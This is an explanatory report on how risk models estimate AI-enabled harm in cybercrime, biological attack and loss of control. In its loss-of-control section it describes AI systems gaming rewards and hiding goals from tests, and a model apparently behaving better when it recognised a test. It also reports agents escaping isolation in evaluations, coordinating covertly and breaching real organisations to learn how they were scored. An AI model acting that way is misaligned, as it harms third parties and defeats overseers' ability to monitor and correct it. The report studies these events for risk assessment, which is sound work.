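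The survey-based estimates use data from two rich countries to represent the whole world, and Lukosiute and colleagues name the lack of comparable data from other countries as a priority for research. The estimates also count spending on defence as damage, so the total could rise if companies respond to AI by buying better protection, even if thefts fall as a result.

With a baseline of $500 billion, AI would have to increase cybercrime by 20% to add $100 billion a year, a level at which some developers' frameworks call for more safeguards. A 2% increase would add $10 billion. Neither increase would be detectable in the total, because the uncertainty about the baseline is nine times the larger increase. Lukosiute and colleagues therefore suggest watching for more specific signs, such as AI-generated code in malware, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in the labour market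 for fraud.

The small-company ransomware scenario, one of the nine SaferAI models, comes to $102 million, about 0.02% of the $500 billion baseline. Even its 95th percentile at saturation, $2.9 billion, is only 0.6%. Murray and colleagues made their scenarios narrow so that experts could estimate them, and they acknowledge that covering most of the world's cyber risk would take many more models. Adding up the nine totals would give neither the world's cyber losses nor the amount that AI adds to them.

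Modellers have started to treat very large single attacks separately. WannaCry, a computer worm that spread worldwide in 2017, cost at most about $10 billion, a small part of one year's losses from cybercrime, but much worse attacks are imaginable. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page lists two reports on such attacks, both from July 2026. Halstead and Righetti model how AI could help attackers develop worms that damage data. Van der Merwe examines an attack on the US power grid that would black out around 100 million people for about a week, some ten thousand times the disruption of any cyberattack on a grid so far. The larger of SaferAI's two power scenarios cuts off about one million customers, so it is little help in estimating the likelihood of a disaster on that scale.

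### What cyber ranges add

A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or AI agents can practise attacks. Range tests are closer to a real break-in than the separate puzzles in Cybench because an agent has to link many steps and recover from its mistakes. In 2026 Folkerts and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested frontier AI agents on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network and reported progress on such long operations. Anterola and colleagues call this range the best public stand-in for the kind of capability that developers' cyber thresholds describe, but say it does not directly estimate how often real attacks would succeed.

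Progress can look sudden when an attack has many steps, because a modest gain in reliability at each step can turn an agent that almost never completes the attack into one that often does. If an agent completes each of 32 steps with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it finishes the whole attack about 3% of the time. At 95% per step it finishes 19% of the time, and at nearly 98% it finishes half the time. Counting the steps an agent completes can therefore reveal improvement long before its first complete attack.

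In the SaferAI equation, a range mainly helps estimate P, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and it covers only part of P. The 32-step range gives every agent the same way in to make results comparable, so it can't measure how likely an agent is to break into a company. A modeller has to estimate that separately, along with the chance that a security team notices the intruder.

The same result also means different things for different attackers. Suppose an agent completes a cyber range in 4 of 10 runs. With so few runs, the 95% interval for its true success rate is roughly 12% to 74%. If an amateur could never have carried out the attack alone, any rate in that interval is a large increase. A professional gang may already succeed more than 40% of the time, so the modeller would need to know how often the gang succeeds with the agent's help, which a test of the agent alone doesn't measure.

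The time such runs take and the money spent on computing can help researchers estimate A, the number of attempts each attacker makes. If a run costs little, an attacker can accept a low success rate and target many companies. At a 1% success rate, a thousand independent attempts give ten successes on average. But researchers can't use a simulated network to estimate N, the number of people who would want to do this, or D, the damage from each success, because these depend on criminals' choices and victims' losses.

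## What do models of AI-assisted biological attack show?

A model of biological attack multiplies the same kinds of quantities as a model of ransomware, but modellers can observe almost none of them. Anterola and colleagues point out that modellers can check estimates about cyberattacks against breach reports, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that there is nothing to check against. Modellers also count the harm in deaths, and a single epidemic could kill millions, so the result depends on a very small probability multiplied by a very large number.

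### How the multiplication behaves

Suppose that 50,000 people have the skills for a biological attack, that each has a one in two million chance of trying in a given year, that 10% of attempts start an epidemic, and that an epidemic kills a million people on average. All four figures are invented. The expected number of deaths is

50,000 × 0.0000005 × 0.10 × 1,000,000 = 2,500 a year

The figures imply one epidemic about every 400 years, with a million deaths in the year it occurs and none in the other years.

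If AI doubles the number of capable people, expected deaths double to 5,000 a year. Doubling the chance that an attempt succeeds has the same effect, and doing both gives 10,000. The total also depends on how often the newly capable people succeed. If AI makes ten times as many people capable, and the 450,000 newcomers succeed as often as the original group, expected deaths rise to 25,000 a year. If the newcomers succeed only 2% of the time, they add 4,500 deaths, for a total of 7,000.

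Past experience is little help in choosing between such estimates. The original figures give a 93% chance of thirty years without an epidemic, and a risk ten times as high would still give a 47% chance.

Anterola and colleagues split an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. Some depend mostly on information, which AI systems supply well, and others on materials and hands-on skill. They argue that even large gains in information may not raise the chance of success much while the practical stages remain hard. This is true of the absolute increase, but the relative increase can still be large. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through the information stages and a 1% chance of getting through the practical ones, perfect information raises the overall chance of success only from 0.5% to 1%, but it doubles the expected deaths. The relative increase is small only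 if attackers already had nearly all the information they needed.

### From a test result to a number of deaths

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models one narrow scenario, in which an individual or very small group makes a known virus and tries to start an epidemic, defined as one that causes at least 10,000 deaths. The model excludes attacks by states and attacks that use agents such as anthrax.

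Righetti asks how the risk would change if future AI systems passed two tests. In the first, a randomised trial finds that AI adds 10 percentage points to the share of STEM graduates (people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics) who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory. In the second, experts give a "satisfactory" score to attack plans that such graduates write with AI. The table shows the main inputs, before any new safeguards.

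| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory, baseline | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Could also manage the rest of the attack | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, baseline | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
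| Would try in a given year, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

Righetti's tables label the 67% and 26% as the shares who would be caught or stopped, but the totals are roughly right only if these are the shares who get through. Both shares stay the same with AI because Righetti assumes that better planning roughly offsets the newcomers' lower ability.

Multiplying the baseline values for each group and adding the results gives 0.0081 attempts a year, or one in about 120 years. Righetti puts the chance that an attempt becomes an epidemic at 20%, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is

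0.0081 × 0.20 ≈ 0.16%

With AI, there are 0.057 attempts a year, and the chance rises to about 1.1%. Righetti's Monte Carlo simulation gives nearly the same figures, 0.15% without AI (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.0% with AI (90% interval 0.15% to 13%).

In the table's baseline, biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk. With AI, their share drops to a fifth and STEM graduates account for 60%, because STEM graduates far outnumber biology PhDs. Part of the increase in risk comes from Righetti's assumption that non-specialists will be twice as willing to try if people know AI has made success more likely. Without that assumption, the yearly chance would be 0.7% instead of 1.1%. No capability evaluation measures this change in willingness.

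Righetti estimates that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average, and that AI assistance would raise expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. At the value that a US government agency places on a life, the extra 12,000 deaths are equivalent to about $100 billion, the level of "severe harm" in OpenAI's safety framework. If AI also helped to identify more dangerous viruses, the total would reach about 52,000.

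However, these totals are the simulation's medians, and an expected value is an average. Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million already gives 3,750 deaths instead of 2,000. If the results are roughly lognormal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), Righetti's 90% intervals imply averages of about 9,000 deaths a year without AI and 80,000 with it. The averages are the right figures to compare with a threshold for expected deaths, even though a few extreme simulation runs largely determine them.

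Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and supplied their own values. Their medians were 0.1% a year without AI and 0.6% with it, close to Righetti's. This agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be, because they had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before they answered.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) makes a similar conversion for cyberattacks. It assumes that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop the rare exploits that a highly destructive worm needs. Under that assumption, the respondents' median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Halstead and Righetti could start from real worms such as WannaCry, but for biological attacks Righetti had no deliberately caused epidemic to start from.

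### What experts forecast

Righetti based several inputs on a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, reported in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams et al., 2025). Respondents estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems had gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. With safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the median fell to about 0.4%.

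The 0.3% is twice Righetti's baseline, but the two figures cover different events. The survey question includes attacks by states and larger groups as well as lone attackers, which raises the probability, but it counts only epidemics at least ten times as deadly as Righetti's minimum, which lowers it.

The troubleshooting test is the Virology Capabilities Test. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* rates it much more informative about real risk than two other common biology benchmarks, because it covers practical know-how that textbooks tend to leave out. Experts score about 22% on it, and by April 2026 the best AI systems scored about 52%. Read literally, the survey suggests that the risk without safeguards is already closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%. But an AI system that can answer questions about an experiment may still be unable to help a beginner carry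 it out.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, without instruction in the tasks. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The main outcome was completing three core tasks used as a proxy for making a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

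Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, against five without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be chance, since the 95% interval for AI's effect runs from about 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

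AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. They also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have made no difference, or even lowered the chance of success, but a threefold gain looks unlikely. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

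The same statistical model estimates that AI multiplies the chance of finishing all three tasks in the sequence by 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Cubing the 1.42 figure would overstate the gain, because it implies that AI nearly triples that chance. Applying 1.32 to STEM graduates and "others" in Righetti's table, and changing nothing else, raises the risk of an epidemic by about 8%, while applying 2.35 raises it by about 35%. Both are far below the sevenfold increase in Righetti's scenario, so the trial is evidence that the AI systems of mid-2025 had not passed the laboratory test in that scenario.

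The trial can't supply Righetti's baseline success rate, because participants received equipment and materials and did the tasks separately. It also doesn't measure what more skilled users could achieve. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for the model to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. When the models gave wrong answers about assembling DNA, beginners often lacked the knowledge to notice. A trained biologist might have caught the mistakes and benefited more from the same model.

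Experts had expected a much larger effect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results. The median forecast was 27% success with AI and 12% without it. Superforecasters were the most accurate, at 16% and 8%, and the 17 virologists were the least accurate, at 40% and 30%. The virologists' median forecast for beginners without AI was more than four times the actual rate, which matters because risk models in biology depend heavily on such specialists.

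When 65 of the forecasters learned the results, their median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked about a future trial in which 25% of participants succeed with AI and 5% without it. The median forecast given this fivefold gain was 0.7%, roughly double the forecast for a trial with no gain. In Righetti's table, a fivefold gain for both non-specialist groups also doubles the risk if everything else stays fixed. The risk in the table rises less than fivefold because most of the baseline risk comes from people who need no help from AI.

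As of October 2026, no published laboratory trial appears to have tested beginners using that year's AI systems. The earlier hands-on studies that Hong and colleagues list were small or short. One of them, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), was a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten participants. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if the larger trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. The forecasters overestimated AI's help in 2025, but Parry and colleagues note that AI systems have tended to beat forecasts on benchmarks.

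### CB-1 and CB-2

Developers can't wait for an eight-week trial before each release. Anthropic's safety policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. An AI model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns stronger attackers, such as teams with expert support, and damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

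In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model that Anthropic treated as having reached CB-1. The AI group in the laboratory trial also had access to this model, but did no better on the core tasks than people with only the internet. Anthropic's decision is compatible with that result because it was a precaution, taken when the company could not rule out CB-1. CB-1 also covers chemical weapons and parts of an attack that the trial left out, such as planning.

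In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and later came to the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI applied the safeguards for its comparable "High" level to GPT-5 while saying that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, and did the same for GPT-5.5 in 2026.

Much of the evidence behind such judgements comes from written tasks. In Anthropic's uplift trials, access to Claude Opus 4 multiplied the scores of written laboratory protocols by 1.82, and Claude Opus 4.5 multiplied them by 1.97, just below the twofold gain Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. The next version, Claude Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues note that the samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so these differences may be noise.

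The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) gives more weight to the written evidence, citing controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons with a frontier AI model. Their results don't contradict the laboratory trial. In Righetti's model, planning affects the chance of managing the rest of the attack, while laboratory skill has its own parameter. A modeller should therefore enter the two results separately instead of averaging them into one uplift figure.

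Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, doubt that hands-on skill is much of a barrier. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and warn that safety assessments which rely on the difficulty of laboratory work may give a false sense of security. One success shows that this is possible, but not how often people fail. The laboratory trial partly supports their view. More than half of the beginners without AI grew cells, a task that supposedly needs a mentor, but very few completed the whole sequence.

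CB-2 is harder to judge than CB-1, partly because of its wording. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic accepts that, on a literal reading, many models already give the "significant help" that CB-2 describes. It thinks this reading poorly matches the risk it has in mind and expects to revise the text. A verdict that a model has not reached CB-2 is therefore a judgement about what the threshold is meant to cover and does not give a modeller a probability to use. Anterola and colleagues consider the evidence too limited to set a common biological threshold for all developers.

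No published laboratory trial has measured how much AI helps trained biologists, the people most relevant to CB-2. Righetti assumes that AI would raise biology PhDs' chance of making the virus from 20% to 40%. That assumption alone raises the modelled risk by about three-quarters, roughly twice as much as the highest plausible gain for beginners in the laboratory trial.

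## How is loss of control modelled without past cases?

No AI system has yet escaped human control in a way that people could not easily reverse, so modellers have no victims or losses to count. The EU's Code of Practice still requires developers to assess loss of control as one of four systemic risks. The Irish Times' *'You should freak out'* (2026) reports that the European Commission has hired METR, the testing company EquiStamp and the research group Epoch AI to help its regulators with work on advanced AI risks, including loss of control.

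### No baseline and no attacker

In the ransomware example, the risk with AI was 3.15 times the risk without it. No such ratio can be calculated for loss of control, because the risk without AI is zero. A modeller can still estimate the marginal risk of a new AI system by comparing it with existing ones, but nobody has measured the risk from those.

In a loss-of-control scenario, the AI system itself may take the harmful steps without any person wanting it to, whereas threat modelling, as Touzet and colleagues note, usually assumes an adversary who intends harm. Uplift studies can't measure what a system does without being asked. Modellers also have no standard list of steps to start from, because loss of control has no equivalent of the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, as Jackson and colleagues point out.

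To model loss of control, the modeller has to estimate the AI system's propensity, meaning how it tends to behave when it has the chance to do harm. In a model of misuse, the motive comes from the criminal instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes experts' disagreement about the risk of loss of control to different expectations about future capabilities, propensities, and how people will deploy the systems.

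Some loss-of-control scenarios don't require the AI system to have a harmful propensity. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) distinguish active loss of control, in which a system works against human oversight, from passive loss of control. In the passive kind, people hand over important decisions, perhaps because their competitors do, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. Most published models, like the review by Uuk and colleagues, cover only the active kind.

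Without past cases, analysts can still find some scenarios by asking how control could fail. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) does this with STPA, which treats a system as a set of control loops. The controller acts on an understanding of the AI system's goal that can be wrong. In one scenario, developers want one goal but training rewards a slightly different one, and their tests don't distinguish the two. For example, a company might want an agent to repair faults in its software, but reward it for making error messages disappear. The agent repairs the faults during testing, but once in use it might switch off the messages instead because that is easier.

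In another scenario, the developers reward the right thing, but training still produces a system that pursues some other goal and behaves well on the tests. The developers would see the same good results in both scenarios, or if nothing were wrong, so they can infer little from those results about which situation they are in.

### A fault tree of superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew one of the first fault trees for AI. Their top event is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. It arises from a "seed AI" that repeatedly improves itself. Six conditions sit under AND gates, so all of them must hold:

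- self-improvement of this kind can produce a superintelligence;
- people build a seed AI;
- containment fails, and the system gains a decisive advantage over humanity;
- human attempts to give it safe goals fail;
- it does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on them.

Barrett and Baum split some of these conditions further and connected them to possible interventions. For instance, review boards could stop a risky project before anyone builds a seed AI. Barrett and Baum did not assign probabilities to the conditions because they thought rigorous estimates would take much more research.

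Barrett and Baum were uncertain even about the logic of their model. They labelled two gates "AND/OR?" because nobody knew whether safe goals would require every safety measure to work or just one. Suppose there are two measures, and each fails with a probability of 0.3, independently of the other. If one working measure is enough, harm occurs only if both fail, which has a probability of 0.09. If both have to work, harm occurs if either fails, which has a probability of 0.51. The choice of gate therefore changes the risk more than fivefold, even though each measure's probability of failure stays the same.

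The tree also reflects the concerns of its time. Every path runs through a superintelligence, so it has no branch for a weaker system that gets out of control, or for many such systems acting together. Barrett and Baum assume, for the sake of analysis, that losing control is not itself a catastrophe, so the harm depends on what the system does next.

### Six premises and a product

Carlsmith (2021), then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, quantified a similar argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* His version relies less on rapid self-improvement. It concerns systems that make plans, understand what power would allow them to do, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. Power helps with almost any goal, so such a system might seek it even if its designers never intended that.

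Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from this cause by 2070. An existential catastrophe here means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
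| Safe versions are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave the third premise 40% because he thought ordinary testing would expose many problems and training against visible power-seeking might help a lot. On the fourth, he expected smaller failures to serve as warnings, and thought developers would have strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. He was less hopeful that developers would coordinate, and expected the less careful ones to put pressure on the rest.

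He called his figures "unstable". Low and high estimates for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to over 10%. His note gives only the new total, but small increases in the premises' probabilities could produce it. For example, raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% gives 10.4%.

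The result also changes with time. A reader in 2026 might treat the first two premises as settled, since companies are spending heavily to build AI agents that plan and act. The probabilities of the remaining four multiply to 9.9%, although the danger of the systems has not changed. Two people who quote different totals may therefore disagree about the danger, or only about how soon the systems will arrive.

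### Does multiplying premises understate the risk?

A person who feels uncomfortable giving any step of an argument a probability above 80% will never give a ten-step argument more than 11%, however strong the case. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the *multiple stage fallacy*, and warns that a motivated sceptic can always list more stages. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) discusses the errors behind it, mainly the failure to assume, at each stage, that all the earlier stages have already happened. Yudkowsky's example is Donald Trump's run for the 2016 Republican nomination. Someone judging his chances at a late stage should have imagined that he had already been winning for months and so looked like a much stronger candidate. Even people who know this rule find it hard to adjust their estimates enough for an event they are only imagining.

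The same error could affect Carlsmith's total. If AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars in damage by seeking power, then safety methods have failed and warnings have not been enough. If a reader who takes this seriously raises the probability of the fourth premise from 65% to 80% and that of the fifth from 40% to 60%, the total rises from 5.1% to 9.5%.

Carlsmith anticipated the objection. Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, so any error must be in the probabilities themselves or in what the premises leave out. He rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak test because he chose the new numbers to be consistent with the old ones. He gave a better reply in the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, where he said that people who make a single overall guess can overlook how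 many separate things have to happen.

He accepts that the product understates the risk in one respect, since a catastrophe could happen even if a premise is false. For example, developers might deploy a dangerous system that doesn't look attractive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that figure much too low in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He thinks it may be more natural to list the ways things could go wrong, any one of which would be enough to cause a catastrophe. If avoiding catastrophe requires five independent things to go right and each has a 90% chance, the risk is 41%.

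This approach has its own bias, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains. Ten independent routes at 5% each give a total probability of about 40%, but if the true figure for each is 2%, the total is only 18%. Few people can tell 2% from 5% for an event that has never happened. A modeller who has time should try both methods, because a long list of routes can exaggerate a risk and a long list of premises can understate it. A large gap between the answers is a sign that some of the inputs are inconsistent.

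### Could it, would it, and would anyone stop it?

Developers mostly ask a narrower question than Carlsmith's, about one AI system during the months in which they plan to use it. They usually argue from whether the system could cause the harm, whether it would try, and whether people or safeguards would stop it. Written as a formula:

P(harm) = P(able) × P(tries | able) × P(not stopped | able and tries)

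Anthropic argues in this way in its sabotage risk reports, though without the numbers. Sabotage here means an AI model acting on its own in a way that contributes substantially to a later catastrophe, for example by deliberately doing poor safety research or tampering with its successors' training. Anthropic had committed to such analyses for AI models that reach its threshold for automated AI research. It published a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and a report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and rated the risk from each model as very low but not negligible. It argued that Opus 4.6 probably had no consistent dangerous goals and was not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence.

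METR reviewed both reports. It agreed with the overall ratings but found weaknesses in the supporting arguments, including that Opus 4.6 may have behaved better when it recognised a test. METR's agreement adds some support for the ratings because it is a separate organisation. But it has worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon, according to The Irish Times, and now also works for the European Commission. Few organisations can do these reviews, so regulators and developers may rely on the same organisation's judgement.

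In April 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for its earlier models. It also considered this model its best aligned so far, meaning that its behaviour best matched what its developers intended. The two statements are compatible because a more capable model can do more damage, and people give it harder tasks and more freedom. Suppose an older model has a 20% chance of being able to cause some harm, a 5% chance of trying if able, and a 10% chance of not being stopped. The product is 0.1%. If a newer model has values of 60%, 3% and 20%, the product is 0.36%. The risk more than triples although the newer model is less likely to try. (All these figures are invented.)

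A reader can't do this calculation with Anthropic's ratings, because "very low" could mean one in a thousand or one in a million, and an increase from one model to the next could be tiny or tenfold.

The evidence on whether AI systems would try is also weak. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of systems released up to mid-2025. They rated how well each study measured the property it claimed to measure, how much of that property it covered, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. Overall, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible". This describes the strength of the evidence, not a probability, so a modeller cannot enter it into the formula.

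Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments, though researchers still dispute whether the systems were pursuing a goal or imitating patterns in an artificial set-up. Two studies gave conflicting evidence on whether AI systems can copy themselves to other computers. The evidence leaned against situational awareness (a system's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances), but the rating ranged from "highly implausible" to "weakly plausible" depending on how strictly the reviewers scored.

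None of the 19 studies did well at showing that its results would hold in the real world. Uuk and colleagues think this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties, because a fully realistic test would itself be dangerous.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tests prediction in contained simulations instead of relying on past cases. The study gave 13 AI models 20 scenarios, each in 20 versions that differed only in surface details, and compared each model's failure rate with a loss-of-control score based on earlier signs in its behaviour. Unlike a verdict of "very low", the resulting failure rate comes from a known number of trials. But 20 versions per scenario is a small sample. Even if they counted as independent trials, a model that failed none of them could still have a true failure rate of up to about 14%. The study also checks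 the score against simulated failures, so a good match would not show whether the score predicts real ones.

### Incidents as near misses

Mid-air collisions are too rare to teach airlines much, so safety investigators also study near misses. When two aircraft pass too close to each other, they ask which safeguards failed and which ones prevented a crash. A risk analyst can treat such a near miss as a precursor event, meaning the first part of an accident that did not run to its end. Then

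expected catastrophes per year = precursors per year × P(catastrophe | precursor)

Four precursors a year, each with a one in a thousand chance of ending in catastrophe, would give 0.004 catastrophes a year, or one every 250 years. Jackson and colleagues note that near misses involving AI are poorly documented. But developers disclosed several in some detail in 2026.

The best documented incident began on 11 July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main aim seemed to be finding out how the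 evaluation was scored.

The breach is relevant to all three parts of the formula. It is direct evidence of ability because the agents broke into a real company and coordinated in large numbers. This evidence is more realistic than any in the studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed.

The breach bears on whether a system would try, because it shows that agents may go far beyond their task without anyone asking. It resembles the scenario in which training rewards X′ instead of X, since the agents were looking for information about a score. It is weaker evidence for the power-seeking Carlsmith describes, in which a system tries to gain lasting power over people.

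The evidence is mixed on whether anyone would stop it. The isolation failed, and the attack lasted until 13 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and press coverage, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. A modeller who assumed that developers notice such behaviour within hours should revise that assumption. But OpenAI then moved to contain the agents, so the breach is not an example of people being unable to regain control.

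The 1,200 agents were in the same evaluation and exchanged messages, so one agent's plan could spread to hundreds of others. The 700 that joined the attack make up 58% of the total, but a 95% interval of about 55% to 61% for the chance that an agent joins an attack would be valid only if the agents had acted independently. For estimating how often such attacks begin, the breach is closer to one event than to 700. One event in a year is compatible with a true rate from about one in 40 years to more than five a year.

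The number of opportunities for such an attack is also unknown. One breach means a rate of 10% if developers ran ten comparable evaluations that year, but 0.01% if they ran ten thousand. Attacks are more likely in tests of hacking skills than in most office work, so a rate from such tests may be too high for ordinary use. It could also be too low, because some incidents go unreported, as with other cyberattacks.

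The rate also changes as developers respond. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. Carlsmith had expected failures to prompt such corrections, which is one reason he gave the fifth premise a probability of only 40%. He also warned that corrections may fail if the underlying problem remains unsolved and careful developers fall behind less careful ones.

Later disclosures showed that the problem was not confined to one company. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its AI models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. OpenAI's response in August did not prevent another failure, though this one was smaller. In September an OpenAI agent got round limits on its internet access during training, according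 to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that training run and then announced a wider pause.

A modeller can learn from these events without calculating a rate. Suppose she had given a 10% chance to the view that today's agents often exceed their limits when it helps their score. If that view is right, she would expect at least one public incident a year with a probability of 90%, and otherwise with a probability of 20%. After seeing an incident, she should raise the 10% to

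(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 33%

The inputs are again invented, and a second incident would justify a smaller update if it had the same cause as the first.

The other factor in the precursor equation, the chance that a breach ends in catastrophe, is much harder to estimate. One expert might put it at one in a thousand and another at one in a million, and counting more breaches will not resolve the disagreement. For each breach, investigators would have to establish what could still have prevented a lasting loss of control. For example, they would need to know whether the agents could have kept running after OpenAI tried to shut them down.

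## How do risk models decide which evaluations to build?

Running more tests, like counting more breaches, does not help if it measures the wrong thing. Another thousand runs of a hacking test will pin down how often an AI system passes it, but the estimate of harm will hardly change if most of the doubt is about how many criminals would use the system. Testers can use a risk model to avoid this mistake if they work in order:

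1. Find the parameter whose uncertainty contributes most to the uncertainty of the result.
2. Ask whether any affordable test could narrow it, and whether a narrower estimate could change a decision.
3. Specify the test, including which results would raise or lower the estimate.
4. Run it.
5. Put the new estimate into the risk model, with its remaining uncertainty, and start again.

Most evaluations did not come about this way. Jackson and colleagues note in their workshop paper that evaluations are usually designed to be reproducible and to compare AI models under simple, controlled conditions. But risk modellers need to know what happens when opponents adapt and an attack has many steps. When no test measures this, they ask experts instead, so the field's heavy reliance on expert judgement is partly due to how the tests are designed.

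### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input contributes to the uncertainty of a result. For example, a risk model might multiply three independent parameters. The number of attackers is uncertain by a factor of 10, meaning that the true value is probably between a tenth of the best guess and ten times it. At the same level of confidence, the chance of success is uncertain by a factor of 2 and the damage per attack by a factor of 1.3.

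Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the variances of independent terms in a sum add up. If each parameter is roughly lognormal, its variance on this scale is proportional to the square of the logarithm of its factor:

(ln 10)² = 5.30, (ln 2)² = 0.48, (ln 1.3)² = 0.07

The total variance is 5.85, of which the number of attackers accounts for about 91%, the chance of success for 8% and the damage for 1%. The result is uncertain by a factor of e^√5.85, or about 11.2.

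If a perfect benchmark removed all doubt about the chance of success, the result would still be uncertain by a factor of 10.2. If analysts instead studied criminal forums and police records, and narrowed the number of attackers to within a factor of 3, the overall uncertainty would drop to a factor of 3.8. Even imperfect threat intelligence would therefore reduce the uncertainty much more here than another benchmark would.

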